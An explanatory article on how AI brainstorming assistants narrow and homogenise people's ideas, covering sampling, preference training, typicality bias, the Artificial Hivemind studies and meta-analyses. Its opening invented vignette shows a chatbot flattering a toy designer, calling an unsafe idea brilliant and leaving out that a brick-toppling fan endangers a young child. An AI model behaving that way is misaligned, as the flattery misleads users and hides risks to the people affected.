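# How AI brainstorming partners can narrow a person's thinking

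## What it means for an assistant to narrow a person's thinking

AI brainstorming partners are chatbots that people use to produce, develop and judge ideas. Most run on a large language model, a program trained on a vast body of text to continue the text it receives. The best known is OpenAI's ChatGPT, released in November 2022. People ask these assistants for product concepts, slogans, gift ideas and story plots. The help often improves the ratings of individual ideas, but it can also leave people with fewer kinds of ideas and less reason to question the one they like.

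The following invented exchange uses a task from experiments by Byung Cheol Lee and Jaeyeon Chung, in which participants had to devise a toy from a fan and a brick. Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine, reports that several of those who used ChatGPT gave their toy the same name, "Build-a-Breeze Castle".

Suppose a toy designer gives that task to a default assistant, meaning a chatbot with no added instruction to agree or to challenge. The chatbot suggests a castle of light bricks whose flags and drawbridge move in the fan's wind. She likes it and starts a list of her own: a windmill, a lighthouse with a turning lamp, a fort with banners. Before opening the chat, she had begun to think of a balancing game, with the brick as the weight and the fan as the opponent, but she never adds it to the list. She returns to the castle and suggests having the fan blow its walls down onto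 the figures inside. The chatbot calls the idea brilliant and doesn't mention that a fan strong enough to topple bricks shouldn't be near a four-year-old. When she asks whether to go ahead, it says yes and offers to draft the packaging, and she stops adding to her list.

Four things went wrong there. First, other designers who type the same request will get castles too. Researchers call this homogenization, a fall in collective diversity, which is how much ideas differ between people working on the same task. Second, her own list stayed close to the castle. Anchoring is the pull of an early suggestion on what a person produces or judges afterwards. Its creative form is fixation, where a person keeps reusing features of an example and misses other directions. Third, the word "brilliant" was more praise than the idea deserved. Such praise is one part of sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to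 agree with, validate or flatter the user more than the case warrants. Fourth, the final yes ended a search that an objection might have reopened.

### One person, many people and a favourite idea

A designer who considers only windmills, lighthouses and forts has a narrow range of ideas. If fifty designers all settle on castles, the industry's range is narrow too, but none of them can tell from her own work alone. The approval at the end made the designer less willing to doubt the item at the top of her list, though it didn't change either range.

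An assistant can make a group's ideas more alike without narrowing the range of any one person's ideas. In *Homogenization Effects of Large Language Models on Human Creative Ideation*, Anderson, Shah and Kreminski (2024) asked 33 people to think up, for example, improvements to a stuffed toy and consequences of very weak gravity. Each person worked part of the time with 2023 versions of ChatGPT 3.5 and part with Oblique Strategies, a deck of cards bearing prompts such as "Turn it upside down". Each person's ideas were about as similar to one another with either aid, but ideas from different people were more similar with ChatGPT. The study is small, and it compares ChatGPT with a card deck rather than with no help. Still, people produced more ideas with ChatGPT, in more detail and in more categories, so they had good reason to feel inventive even though the group's ideas were more alike.

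The effect extends beyond that study. *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026), a meta-analysis of 19 studies, found a small but statistically significant homogenizing effect on average. The effect's practical importance also depends on how many people rely on the same few assistants. Individuals have little incentive to use them less. In the metaphor-writing experiment in *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026), writers who took their ideas from an AI generally got higher ratings, but the group's ideas became less diverse.

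Counting a person's ideas doesn't measure their willingness to doubt a favourite, so that needs a separate test. The test is what the person does after an assistant questions the idea, objects to it or offers evidence against it. Some people go back and look for alternatives, which a person who never meets pushback has no occasion to do.

Psychologists make a related distinction between divergent thinking, which means producing many different possible answers, and convergent thinking, which means refining them and choosing one. *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (Kumar, Jordan and colleagues, 2025) used a common test for each. In the Alternate Uses Test, people list unusual uses for an ordinary object, such as a pair of pants as a makeshift flag. In the Remote Associates Test, they look for the one word that links three others (cottage, Swiss and cake all go with cheese). Homogenization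 and fixation are mostly failures of divergent thinking. Praise and easy agreement harm convergent thinking, because someone who hears that every idea is brilliant has no basis for choosing among them. The Remote Associates Test is an imperfect stand-in for that kind of choice because it has a correct answer, unlike a toy company's decision between a castle and a balancing game.

### How a model arrives at a suggestion

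A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. It then picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats until the answer is complete. This random selection, called sampling, is why the same question can produce different answers. A setting called temperature controls how often the model picks less probable tokens. When the temperature is near zero, the model almost always picks the most probable one.

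Together, these small draws determine how likely the model is to produce a given idea. If a model has a 60% chance of answering the fan-and-brick request with a castle, ten designers who ask it separately will get about six castles between them, however independent they feel. Lennart Meincke, who led a reanalysis of Lee and Chung's data, told Knowledge at Wharton that repeated answers "all come from the same underlying distribution". Within a single conversation, the range of ideas narrows further because the model's earlier ideas become part of the text on which the next draw depends. Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026) argue in *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* that this produces something very like human fixation.

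Predicting text does not by itself make a useful assistant, so developers add preference training. People, or models imitating people, rate candidate answers, and the developer adjusts the model to make the higher-rated kinds of answer more probable. Deng and colleagues point out that developers merge many annotators' ratings into one signal. An answer that most raters find agreeable therefore beats one that a few would have loved. Raters can reward both familiar ideas and compliments because they are easy to like.

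### Measuring variety

The simplest measure is the share of ideas that only one person in the group produced. In Meincke's reanalysis of the fan-and-brick task, this share was 6% for people who used ChatGPT and 100% for people who worked without it. The measure is easy to understand, but it depends heavily on group size, because each extra participant may duplicate someone else's idea.

The chance that two randomly drawn ideas differ is a steadier measure. If p is the share of the pool that each distinct idea takes up, the chance is 1 − Σp². If ten designers bring ten different toys, each p is 0.1, the squares sum to 0.10 and the chance is 0.90. It falls short of 1 because the draw can pick the same designer's idea twice. If six of the ten instead bring the castle and the other four each bring a different toy, the squares sum to 0.36 + 0.04 = 0.40 and the chance drops to 0.60.

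The effective number of ideas is 1 divided by the sum of squares. It is the number of equally common ideas that would produce the same chance. The first group of designers has an effective number of 10. The group with six castles has 2.5, although it has five different toys.

Both measures require someone to decide when two ideas, such as a fort and a castle, count as the same. Many researchers use embeddings to do this. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and it gives texts with similar meanings lists that point in similar directions. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 when they point the same way and near 0 when the texts are barely related. Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, illustrate this with three products for college students. The embeddings of an adjustable book holder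 and an adjustable laptop riser are close together, and the embedding of a strap that attaches a water bottle to a backpack is far from both.

To score a whole pool, researchers subtract each pair's similarity from 1 and average over all pairs. In the notation of *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* (2026), with N ideas and embeddings z scaled to length 1, this is

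D = 2 / (N(N − 1)) × Σ (1 − zᵢ·zⱼ), summed over all pairs i < j.

Terwiesch and colleagues compared 200 product ideas that MBA students wrote in 2021 with ideas GPT-4 produced in 2023 from the same instructions. The average similarity was 0.22 among the students' ideas and 0.41 among GPT-4's, so D is about 0.78 for the students and 0.59 for GPT-4.

Embeddings respond to wording as well as meaning. Deng and colleagues give two examples from fitness products. Two people wrote, in different words, that one should eat plenty of fruit every day, and their ideas scored a similarity of only 0.37. A model's ideas for a smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope scored 0.71, though they are different products, because both descriptions mentioned sensors, tracking and an app. Models vary their wording less than people do, so embeddings exaggerate how much more varied people's ideas are.

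As an alternative, Deng and colleagues sorted every idea by industry context, psychological need and product form, and counted how many categories each pool covered. People's ideas still covered far more categories than those from GPT-4o without special prompting, but the standardised gap was two to three times as large when they used embeddings. Terwiesch and colleagues checked for the same problem by having a model rewrite all 400 of their ideas, and 80 to 90% of the difference remained. The direction of the finding therefore looks reliable, but its size depends a good deal on the measure.

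### Why variety matters when only the best idea counts

A company that brainstorms usually keeps one idea, or a handful, and discards the rest. Girotra, Terwiesch and Ulrich (2010) argue in *Idea Generation and the Quality of the Best Idea* that it would rather have one outstanding idea and 99 bad ones than 100 merely good ones. They treat each idea as a random draw from a distribution of quality. The expected quality of the best draw rises with the number of ideas, their average quality and, under ordinary conditions, the spread in their quality. The outcome also depends on whether the company can recognise the best idea.

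To illustrate the effect of spread with invented numbers, suppose two ways of brainstorming each produce ideas whose quality is normally distributed. The erratic one has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 20, while the polished one has a mean of 58 and a standard deviation of 10. The expected best of ten independent ideas is about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. That is about 81 for the erratic process (50 + 1.54 × 20) and about 73 for the polished one.

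| Number of ideas | Expected best, erratic (mean 50, spread 20) | Expected best, polished (mean 58, spread 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 58 |
| 2 | 61 | 64 |
| 3 | 67 | 66 |
| 10 | 81 | 73 |
| 100 | 100 | 83 |

The polished process is better for someone who will have only one idea, but with three or more ideas, the erratic process yields the stronger top idea. An assistant that raises the average quality of ideas while making very good and very bad ones rarer could therefore help nearly every user and still lower the quality of the best idea a large group finds.

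People are poor at recognising their best ideas, even when nobody is flattering them. Girotra and colleagues put 44 product-design students into groups of four for half an hour. Groups either worked together throughout or spent the first ten minutes apart. Those that started apart produced about 28 ideas, compared with 12 for the others, and outside judges rated their top five ideas 0.85 points higher for business value on a ten-point scale. When the groups chose their own favourites, the advantage in business value disappeared, though a smaller one in purchase intent remained. The groups' rankings of their own ideas correlated with the judges' at less than 0.2.

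The argument so far depends on spread in quality, but the measures in the previous section capture variety of meaning. According to Girotra and colleagues, ideas that meet a similar need or use a similar solution are likely to be about equally good, which is a reason to expect variety and spread to go together. Their evidence was mixed. Groups that built more on each other's ideas showed less spread in purchase intent, but not in business value.

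In the comparison by Terwiesch and colleagues, GPT-4's ideas were far more alike in meaning than the students' but varied about as much in quality, which the researchers measured by asking college-age people whether they would buy the product. GPT-4's ideas also scored higher on average, at 46 to 49% against 40% for the students'. On that task and by that measure, GPT-4's narrower range did not keep it from producing most of the best ideas, as it supplied 35 of the top 40 among the 400. The further a student's idea was from the nearest GPT-4 idea, the less people wanted to buy the product.

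The remaining argument for variety rests on uncertainty. Purchase intent is an early guess about a product that does not exist yet, and ideas that share a premise will all fail if it is wrong. If shops already have too many castles, six of the ten toys will fail together, and no difference in their earlier ratings would have revealed this. Terwiesch and colleagues similarly value diversity because it helps produce a set of ideas that holds up under different assumptions. This is a good reason to care about variety, but a less direct one than the table suggests.

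### Groups lost ideas before AI

Unaided human brainstorming is also an imperfect standard, because groups often produce fewer ideas than the same number of people working alone. *Productivity Loss In Brainstorming Groups* (Diehl and Stroebe, 1987) collected 22 experiments that compared the two. The experimenters pooled the ideas of the people working alone and counted duplicates once. In 18 experiments, the people working alone produced more ideas. The other four, which all used groups of two, showed no difference. Alex Osborn, whose 1957 book on brainstorming was influential, had claimed that the average person thinks up twice as many ideas in a group as alone.

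Diehl and Stroebe traced most of the loss to production blocking, which occurs because only one member of a group can speak at a time and the others have to wait. In their fourth experiment, 60 psychology students had fifteen minutes to suggest ways of reducing unemployment in Germany. Sets of four people who worked alone and spoke whenever they liked averaged 106 different ideas between them, while real groups of four averaged 56. In other conditions, each person sat in a separate room with lights that showed when another member was talking, and could speak only when no light was on. These groups averaged 38 ideas when the members could hear one another and 46 when they could not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Groups that had the same lights but were told to ignore them averaged 103.

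Waiting for a turn cut output by half or more, though the figures are rough because each condition had only three sets of four people. The real groups talked for only 73% of their sessions, so lack of time was not the reason. Nijstad, Stroebe and Lodewijkx proposed in *Production blocking and idea generation* that the delay between having an idea and voicing it interferes with thinking up the next one.

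A person working alone with a chatbot doesn't have to wait for colleagues to finish speaking, and so may produce more ideas than a meeting would, even while the chatbot gives everyone the same idea. Comparing chatbot users with a meeting is therefore a weak test of the chatbot. A stronger test compares them with people who think separately and then pool their lists.

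## Why models keep offering the same ideas

Sampling lets a model vary its answers, but many assistants barely do. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which five separate requests for a joke about coffee all produce the one where the coffee files a police report because it got mugged. Researchers call this mode collapse, after the mode, the statistical term for the most common value.

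The model can write other coffee jokes. A base model has learned to predict text but has not yet gone through preference training. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) notes, in a review of earlier work, that a base model usually writes more varied text than the assistant developers make from it. Much of the research therefore looks for the cause of the repetition in the later training.

### How a slight preference narrows a model

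Psychologists have long found that people tend to like familiar, easily read text and to think it more truthful. Zhang and colleagues argue that if the people rating a model's answers give such text even slightly higher marks than it deserves, which they call typicality bias, preference training teaches the model to favor it too.

In their derivation, each answer y earns a reward, the score that training tries to raise. Leaving out random noise, the reward has two parts:

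reward(y) = true quality(y) + α × log p(y)

Here p(y) is the probability the base model gives the answer. It stands in for familiarity because a model trained on a vast amount of text gives conventional answers high probabilities. The number α measures how much raters favour the more familiar of two equally good answers.

Training doesn't pursue reward alone. It also applies a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the base model. A known result gives the best compromise: multiply each base probability by exp(reward/β), then rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1. The familiarity part of the reward contributes exp(α log p(y)/β), which is the same as p(y) to the power α/β. Multiplying that by the original p(y) gives

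new p(y) ∝ p(y)^γ × exp(true quality(y)/β), where γ = 1 + α/β.

If α is above zero, γ is above one. When several answers are equally good, the quality factor is the same for all of them and cancels out, leaving only the power γ. Suppose a base model gives three equally funny coffee jokes probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If α equals β, γ is 2. Squaring the probabilities gives 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, and dividing each by their total, 0.38, gives about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11.

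| | Base model | Power of 2 | Power of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joke A | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.92 |
| Joke B | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.07 |
| Joke C | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Effective number of jokes | 2.6 | 2.0 | 1.2 |

Even a slight preference for familiar answers among raters can have a large effect, because the effect depends on the size of that preference relative to β, which controls how closely the model stays to the base model. With the same raters, a smaller β lets the model move further from the base model and narrows its answers more. The narrowing is greatest for open-ended requests, which have many answers of similar quality. When one answer is clearly better than the rest, its quality can outweigh familiarity.

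### Evidence for typicality bias, and other causes

To test whether α is above zero, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a public set of answers that people had rated separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with the same correctness rating. Within these pairs, the answer to which a base model assigned a higher probability also tended to have the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each give or take 0.07.

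That is good evidence that raters favour predictable text, but weaker evidence that they are wrong to. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and clear writing may well be more predictable, so part of α could reflect real quality. We also can't tell from the estimate alone how much any commercial assistant's output has narrowed, because that also depends on the developer's β and the scale of the rewards.

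Preference training may be one reason models keep offering the same ideas. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) reports that Liu found models kept their variety through supervised fine-tuning, in which they imitate example answers, but lost it during preference training. Afterwards, for 40 to 79% of the questions in one test, TruthfulQA, the answers all meant the same thing. However, TruthfulQA consists of factual questions, for which giving the same answer repeatedly is not a fault.

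*Verbalized Sampling* also lists causes that other researchers have proposed. They include merging raters' tastes into one signal and using a training method that tends to amplify majority preferences. Supervised fine-tuning can also overfit its examples, and the fixed template that marks the turns of a chat may restrict answers further. The evidence on fine-tuning is mixed. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that fine-tuned models were sometimes more varied and sometimes less varied than the data they were meant to match, depending on the model and the dataset. It treats preference training as a separate problem that persists as developers collect more ratings.

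Typicality bias can't by itself explain why models from different companies give the same answer. Suppose two base models both give the three jokes probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Their chance of telling the same joke is 0.38, and squaring the probabilities raises it to 0.50. If the second model instead has the opposite preferences, with probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the chance of a match starts at 0.29 and squaring lowers it to 0.19, because each model favours a different joke more strongly. On this account, preference training makes models from different companies more alike only if they already favoured similar answers.

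Models probably keep offering the same ideas because they learned from much the same text. Emily Wenger of Duke University says in Dolan (2026), *Scientists tested the creativity of AI models*, that most models train on "roughly the same data" from the internet. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) names Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, as one shared source. It adds that the models have similar designs, learn the same task of predicting the next token, and go through overlapping fine-tuning.

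### The Artificial Hivemind

The best-known evidence that different models give similar answers comes from Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*. They collected about 26,000 requests with no single right answer that real users had sent to GPT-4. About 15% involved brainstorming. For the main experiment, they gave 100 requests to more than 70 models and collected 50 answers to each request from every model. They describe 25 of the models in detail, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and several of Alibaba's Qwen models.

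Each model gave similar answers to the same request. When a model answered a request 50 times, the average cosine similarity between the embeddings of its answers was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarities from 0.71 to 0.82. Asked to describe a line of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrases "sleek, without compromising" and "with bold, eye-catching". Two Qwen models wrote identical mottos for a self-help page. In the paper's main example, 25 models responded to a request for a metaphor about time. On a two-dimensional map of the embeddings, their answers formed one large group around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

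Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers and compared them with the scores of reward models, the programs that replace human raters during training. The scores agreed less with the ratings when people thought the answers were about equally good. A reward model that favours one of several answers people like equally would push training towards that answer without good reason. Some of the drop in agreement is probably statistical, since any correlation tends to weaken among items of similar quality.

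In September 2026, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues challenged the main illustration, the measure of similarity and the remedy in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* They asked 15 newer models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI for 50 metaphors about time each, and had Claude Fable 5 label what every answer compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 answers. Thirty-six other images appeared less often, including a sculptor, a pickpocket and a glacier. A weaver appeared in 13.6% of answers. In the answers Jiang and colleagues shared from 43 models in their own study, the river's share was 90.2% and weaving's was 3.3%.

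So the answers don't fall into two clusters, but they still show little variety. Much of the tail comes from 132 answers, mostly from five of the models, that listed several metaphors instead of one. Of the 617 answers that used a single metaphor, 85.1% used the river. Schaeffer and colleagues don't dispute this concentration. They argue that the tail matters for the remedy, because if other images already appear in answers to an ordinary request, a user or developer may be able to bring them forward without retraining the model. They also tried eleven other topics, such as love, travel and food, and found that answers about time were among the least varied, so the original example favoured the claim that models give similar answers.

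### What a similarity score needs

A similarity score of 0.8 means little unless we know how high two different ideas would score. In Deng and colleagues' example, the smart kettlebell and smart jump rope scored 0.71 despite being different ideas.

*Artificial Hivemind* used pairs of answers to different requests as its baseline, and these have similarity scores between 0.1 and 0.2. Almost any two sensible answers to the same request would score higher. Schaeffer and colleagues used Jiang and colleagues' data to build a stricter comparison from pairs of answers that gave different ideas for the same request, such as time as a river and time as a thief. They identified these pairs by having a language model label the ideas (15 requests) and by grouping the embeddings (50 requests). The typical similarity was 0.70 with the first method and 0.72 with the second.

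| Pairs of answers | Share with similarity above 0.8 |
|---|---|
| Different requests | about 0.05% |
| Same request, different ideas (labels) | 20% |
| Same request, different ideas (groups) | 32% |
| Same request, any ideas (Jiang and colleagues) | 61% |

Between a fifth and a third of pairs with different ideas pass the 0.8 mark. The original pairs pass it 1.9 to 3.1 times as often, so a real effect remains, but it is far smaller than the comparison with unrelated requests suggests. The stricter comparison may understate the effect, because its pairs also come from models, and any style the models share would make more of those pairs pass.

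People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so a model that does so most of the time might be reproducing a human habit. Finding out how unusual the models' sameness is would require comparing their answers with people's. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with online workers but dropped it because they suspected that language models had written most of the answers.

*Artificial Hivemind* differs in wording between versions. The version that Schaeffer and colleagues quote says the field needs "more generalizable solutions" in training. Another version describes training as one part of a broader remedy and says outright that unrelated answers are "not a matched baseline". This milder version concedes much of the criticism, although the figures are the same.

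Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of the metaphor request on all 15 models to test whether the remedy requires a change in training. One told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. Another told it to work out what most language models would write and then write something else. Every rewording raised the measured spread of the embeddings in most comparisons. With the strongest rewordings, the share of the most common idea fell from 48% to about 34% of the answers that the labelling model could classify.

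It is less clear whether the answers contained more ideas. The effective number of ideas per topic rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance, and the share of answers that the labelling model couldn't classify roughly doubled. The researchers also didn't check whether the metaphors were good. Their result shows that prompts can change measured diversity, but users can't count on a clever phrase alone to get more distinct ideas.

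### The same tests for models and people

In *We're Different, We're the Same*, Wenger and Kenett (2025) compare models with people, though on simpler tasks. They gave 22 models and 102 people three tests: the Alternate Uses Test, a chain of associations from a starting word, and a list of ten words as unrelated as possible. The main analysis included only seven models, each from a different developer, so that near-copies from one company would not inflate the similarity. These were 2024 models, such as GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.

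Individually, the models did about as well as people, scoring slightly higher for originality on two tests and lower on the word chain. But the models' answers were much more alike than people's. The table shows the average distance (1 minus similarity) between two respondents' answers.

| Test | Seven models | 102 people |
|---|---|---|
| Alternate uses | 0.46 | 0.74 |
| Word chain | 0.53 | 0.84 |
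| Ten unrelated words | 0.67 | 0.82 |

Because both groups did the same task, the comparison avoids the main weakness of *Artificial Hivemind*. Writing style could still explain part of the gap, so Wenger and Kenett repeated the alternate-uses analysis with only one-word answers. The gap narrowed by about half, with scores of 0.71 for the models and 0.85 for the people. Some volunteers might also have used a chatbot to answer, so Wenger and Kenett compared them with earlier groups tested in person before chatbots were common. The earlier groups' answers were about as varied.

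Switching to another company's model would have helped very little. On a longer list of objects, five Llama models averaged a distance of 0.441 from one another, and the seven unrelated models averaged 0.445. Instructions to be creative helped more. A prompt with a demand for bold answers and the promise of a $200 reward raised the distance on alternate uses from 0.46 to 0.58, still well below the human 0.74. But an instruction to be bland and unoriginal also raised it, to 0.49, so some of the gain may come from giving any unusual instruction.

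### Raising the temperature

The obvious remedy is to make the sampling more random by raising the temperature, a setting people often call the "creativity parameter". *Is Temperature the Creativity Parameter of Large Language Models?* (Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues, 2024) takes its title from that name. At temperature T, a model raises the probability of every possible next token to the power 1/T, then rescales the results so they sum to 1. A temperature of 2 would exactly undo the squaring in the coffee example if each joke were a single token.

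A joke is dozens of tokens long, and the model applies the temperature to each one, so raising it adds randomness to spelling and grammar as well as to ideas. Suppose that at a temperature of 1, three sensible tokens each have a 33% chance of coming next in a sentence, and a thousand unsuitable ones share the remaining 1%. At a temperature of 1.5, the unsuitable tokens' share rises to about 24%, and at 2 it rises to about 65%. One unsuitable token can spoil a sentence, and the model then has to continue from it.

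Experiments are consistent with the arithmetic. Dolan reports that when Wenger and Kenett raised the temperature for the 2026 *PNAS Nexus* version of their study, the answers became more varied but soon turned into gibberish that no longer met the task. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* reports that Peeperkorn and colleagues found something similar, with higher temperature related only weakly to novelty and more strongly to incoherence.

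Developers can limit the damage by excluding improbable tokens before each draw. Jiang and colleagues tried one such method, min-p, at a temperature of 2. Min-p sets the cut-off based on the probability of the most likely token. Near-identical answers became rarer, but 61% of pairs of answers still had a similarity above 0.8. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that this failure is weak evidence about other remedies. Schaeffer and others had earlier reanalysed human ratings collected by min-p's developers and found no sign that the method increases diversity.

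### Whether newer models are more varied

Most of these experiments used models that companies have since replaced, and the evidence on the trend is mixed. The hopeful result comes from *What and Whose Knowledge?* by Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), a study led from the University of Copenhagen. They tested 27 systems, released between late 2022 and 2025, on 155 topics ranging from nuclear weapons to K-pop. For each topic, they worded the request for information in 200 different ways, such as asking for an essay. They then split the answers into 70 million claims, grouped those with the same meaning, and calculated an effective number of claims for each system. Their formula uses entropy instead of the sum of squares, but the result has the same interpretation.

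Newer systems covered more claims than older ones in every model family except Qwen, with the largest jumps in Google's Gemma 3 and OpenAI's GPT-5. None matched a simple web search: the top 40 Google results for a topic scored 3,110 on average, while GPT-5, the best system, scored 2,621. Search was at least 18.7% more varied than GPT-5. The University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026) describes GPT-5 as 18.7% less varied than Google, but GPT-5's score is about 16% lower.

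Giving a system retrieved web pages raised its score substantially. Larger models scored lower than smaller ones, perhaps because they memorise more and so repeat the same common claims. The score counts claims whether or not they are true, so a higher score isn't always better. The study also concerns information, and a system could produce more information about K-pop without producing more ideas for toys.

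The trend looks worse on creative requests. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (2026) compared models released from 2023 onwards on the Alternate Uses Test and the 100 requests from *Artificial Hivemind*, and found that their answers had grown more alike. The 15 models that Schaeffer and colleagues tested, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, repeated themselves about as much as older models, with an average similarity of 0.805 between one model's answers to the same request. Both trends can hold because a model can cover more facts while its most common metaphor is still the same as other models'.

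*IDEAFix* (2026), the closest of these studies to ordinary brainstorming, gave models from several companies creative briefs and varied the prompts. Some briefs and prompts made individual ideas rarer, but the models' solutions still overlapped heavily, and most leaned towards digital technology.

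## How shared assistance makes different people's ideas alike

People can choose among a model's suggestions, rewrite them or ignore them, so a repetitive model could in principle leave its users' ideas as varied as before. Researchers were testing this before ChatGPT existed. Anderson and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment by Arnold and colleagues in which single-word suggestions from a smartphone keyboard led people to write more predictably. In 2023, Padmakumar and He had people write short argumentative essays with either the base model GPT-3 or InstructGPT, a version that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. The essays became more alike only with InstructGPT, as one would expect if the later training causes much of the narrowing.

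### Better stories that resembled one another

In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) measured both the individual gain and the collective loss in one experiment. They asked 293 people in Britain to write an eight-sentence adventure story for teenagers and young adults, set on the open seas, in a jungle or on another planet. One group wrote without AI help. Another could press a button to get a three-sentence story idea from GPT-4, and a third could press it up to five times. Writers could not change the prompt or paste the idea into their story. Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing that some writers had received help.

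Readers rated stories from the groups with help 5% higher for novelty when one idea was available and 8% higher when five were. Ratings for usefulness, which covered how suitable and publishable a story seemed, were 4% and 9% higher. The gains went mostly to people who had scored poorly on a test that asked them to list ten unrelated words. With five ideas available, their ratings matched those of the high scorers, whose own ratings hardly changed.

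The stories also became more alike. Doshi and Hauser compared each story's embedding with the average of the others in its group, on a scale from 0 to 100. Access to one GPT-4 idea raised the similarity by 0.87 points and access to five raised it by 0.72, so letting people ask for more ideas did little to prevent the effect. These increases are about a tenth of the range among unaided stories, which spanned only 8.1 points because stories about three set adventures are bound to score close together. Stories from the two groups with help were also about 5% closer to GPT-4's ideas than the unaided stories were, so the writers probably moved towards the same small stock of plots.

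GPT-4 received the same prompt every time in that experiment, which may have made its ideas more alike than those a real user would see. But people who can write their own prompts often just copy the task they were given. When Anderson and colleagues compared ChatGPT with a deck of Oblique Strategies cards, 31 of their 36 participants pasted the task into ChatGPT word for word.

The homogenization effect in that study was d = 0.47, meaning that the two averages differed by a little under half a standard deviation, a measure of the typical spread of the scores. The difference was only just statistically significant. In a simpler count, people using ChatGPT averaged 0.74 ideas that nobody else had, compared with 0.97 for people using the cards, a difference that could be due to chance.

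Anderson and colleagues suggest that the cards preserve variety because they are harder to use. A card that reads "Destroy the most important thing" doesn't mention stuffed toys, so people have to work out their own connections, which differ. But they can copy a sentence from ChatGPT straight onto their list. Participants took 64% of the credit for ideas they had with the cards and 48% for ideas they had with ChatGPT.

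Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2025) reanalysed five experiments by Lee and Chung, who had found that people using ChatGPT had more creative ideas. According to the Mack Institute's *New in Nature*, the ideas were significantly less diverse with ChatGPT in 37 of 45 statistical comparisons. Those comparisons all draw on the same five experiments, so they are much weaker evidence than 37 independent results would be. The most extreme case was a task to invent a toy using a fan and a brick, in which nine people separately came up with the name "Build-a-Breeze Castle".

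### When AI ideas made a group more varied

The largest of these early experiments had the opposite result. *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues, 2025) studied people who saw AI ideas mixed in with other people's but had no chatbot to consult. The 844 volunteers ranked example uses for a common object, such as a tyre or a shoe, by creativity and then added one use of their own. Each new idea became an example for the next participants, in chains of 20 responses. People had written all the examples in some chains, while in others ChatGPT-3.5 had written a few or many of them, with or without a label saying so.

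People who saw many AI examples produced a more varied pool of ideas. The difference, measured by Cliff's delta, was 0.31 when the examples were labeled and 0.26 when they weren't. Cliff's delta is 0 when two groups don't differ and 1 when every value in one exceeds every value in the other. Seeing a few AI examples had a much smaller effect (0.11) without labels and no detectable effect with them. The ideas were no more creative in any condition, as scored by a model trained to imitate human ratings.

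The probable reason is that ChatGPT's examples came from outside the chain. Without AI, ideas became more alike as the chain went on, because each participant was looking at what the last few had written. ChatGPT's examples interrupted this, and where there were many of them, variety did not decline.

The comparison is therefore with people who were already influencing one another, whereas in Doshi and Hauser's experiment it was with people writing alone. A few AI ideas shown in a meeting may well widen a discussion that keeps returning to the same ideas. But that is little evidence about fifty designers who each work alone with a chatbot and would otherwise have started from their own ideas.

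### The pooled estimates

Individual results are mixed, but across 61 effect sizes, the conference version of de Rooij and Biskjaer's meta-analysis, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), found an average homogenizing effect of d = 0.334. If similarity scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen result from people with AI would score higher for similarity than one from people without it about 59% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect.

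The effect was strongest when people had to solve a defined problem, such as improving public transport, rather than do an open-ended exercise, such as listing uses for a paperclip (Dolan, 2026, *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*). Dolan suggests that people rely more on a model's predictable suggestions when the task demands a specific solution. If so, the experiments with tyres and shoes may understate the effect on ordinary work, which mostly consists of defined problems.

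De Rooij and Biskjaer also pooled studies comparing essays and artworks published before and after AI tools became common, and again found a small loss of diversity. Only a few such studies exist, and what people publish may have changed over that time for other reasons.

Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Generative AI and Creativity*, used 28 studies with 8,214 participants to estimate how AI help affects people's performance and the diversity of their ideas. They measured both effects with Hedges' g, which is Cohen's d corrected for small samples. People with AI help outperformed people without it (g = 0.27), but their ideas were less diverse (g = -0.86).

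| Meta-analysis | What it compares, with and without AI | Studies | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holzner and colleagues | Creativity of each person's work | 28 in the whole review | 0.27 higher |
| *Uneven Gains* | Creativity of each person's work | 44 | 0.54 higher |
| Holzner and colleagues | Diversity across people | 4 | 0.86 lower |
| de Rooij and Biskjaer | Similarity across people | 19 | 0.33 higher |

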